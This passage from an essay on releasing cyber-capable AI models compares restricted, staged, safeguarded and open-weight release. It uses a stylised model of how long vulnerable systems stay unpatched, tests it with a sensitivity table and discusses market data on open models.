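Open release earns the developer little directly, because anyone with enough chips can sell the same model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises Mozilla's report on this. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were open. Closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. That share may have changed since then, and both figures cover only one marketplace. Even so, businesses were clearly willing to pay much more for closed models than the number of tokens used would suggest.

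Price explains part of the gap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using the full 100 million tokens, cost about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $85 on Claude Opus 4.6. An attempt on DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $1.19, though that model got less far. A company that gives away its weights has to earn money from something else, such as hosting, and has less to spend on training the next model.

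The entry on dependence is doubtful. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's report describes the model as open but "not runnable by most who hold it". On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the leader. Most users will therefore rent an open model from a hosting company. They still depend on a supplier, but they can move the same model to another host, which customers of Mythos 5.2 could not do.

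### One decision, four forms

Suppose a developer has a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders need four months of access to search their code, write fixes and install them. An equally capable open-weight model will be available after six months. The firms the developer would approve are responsible for half of the vulnerable systems.

A simple way to compare these forms of release is by how long the average system remains unrepaired after attackers gain the ability to exploit it.

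- **Restricted release.** Approved firms finish after four months, two months before the open equal arrives, so their systems are never exposed. Everyone else starts in month six and finishes in month ten, which exposes them for four months. The average is two.
- **Staged release.** The developer puts the model on general sale, without filters, after two months, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Approved firms are exposed for two months and everyone else for four, so the average is three.
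- **Safeguarded general release.** Approved firms get the full model, as with Mythos 5. The public version refuses to write exploits but still reviews and repairs code, as GPT-6 Astra does. Other defenders take half as long again with it, so they need six months and finish just as the open equal arrives. If the filters hold, the average is zero.
- **Open-weight release.** Defenders and attackers start on the same day, and every system is exposed for four months.

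All the numbers except the six-month lag are invented, so the ranking is only as reliable as the assumptions. The table shows the average exposure in months when one assumption is changed at a time.

| What changes | Restricted | Staged | Safeguarded | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Repairs take eight months (twelve with the public version) | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| The open equal arrives after three months | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
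| Approved firms cover 90% of systems | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 4 |
| The filters block repair work too | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The filters fail after one month | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attackers get the full model in a leak on the first day | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Slower repairs lengthen the exposure under every form. A faster open equal lengthens it under restricted and safeguarded release but not under staged release, where the general sale after two months has already ended the head start. Neither change alters the order. As long as nothing leaks, the months of exposure that a restricted or staged release saves, compared with open release, come to:

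share of systems covered × the shorter of the head start and the repair time

In the first row this is half of four months, which is two. A 13-day preview would save about six days.

A head start longer than the repair time does not reduce average exposure any further. If defenders need four months, the developer could put the model on general sale after month four and leave the average exposure at two months. The excluded defenders would get the model two months sooner, and the developer would start earning from general sales. A developer that restricts a model for security reasons ought to find out how long repairs take and plan the end of the restriction around that. Anthropic did not set an end date in April.

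*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published two weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, argues that open models have made restriction pointless. Under the formula, this would be true if the lag fell to almost nothing. With a three-month lag, restriction still saves a month and a half, and every recent estimate puts the cybersecurity lag at more than three months.

Filters and leaks change the ranking of the release options. Safeguarded release is best if the filters hold for more than three months, and restricted release is better if they fail sooner. If the filters also stop honest defenders from repairing their code, safeguarded release protects systems no better than restricted release. It would still let everyone use the model for other work, a large benefit that the table doesn't count.

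A leak does the most harm under a restricted release, because attackers can start work immediately while the excluded defenders can't begin repairs until an equally capable open model arrives. In this example, a leak within the first three months makes restriction worse than publishing the weights. The figures exaggerate the harm, since they treat a leak to one criminal group as if every attacker had the model. But they suggest that a developer who discovers a serious leak and can't close it should widen access for defenders at once, though the usual instinct would be to tighten it.

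Under any form of release, attackers can work backwards from the fixes published during the four months of repairs, and open models now make that cheap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases, before the updates had reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. If fixes become public a month before most machines install them, even the approved firms' systems are exposed for that month, and average exposure under restricted release rises from 2 months to 2.5. Getting updates onto machines faster would remove that extra half-month without anyone having to decide who may use the model.
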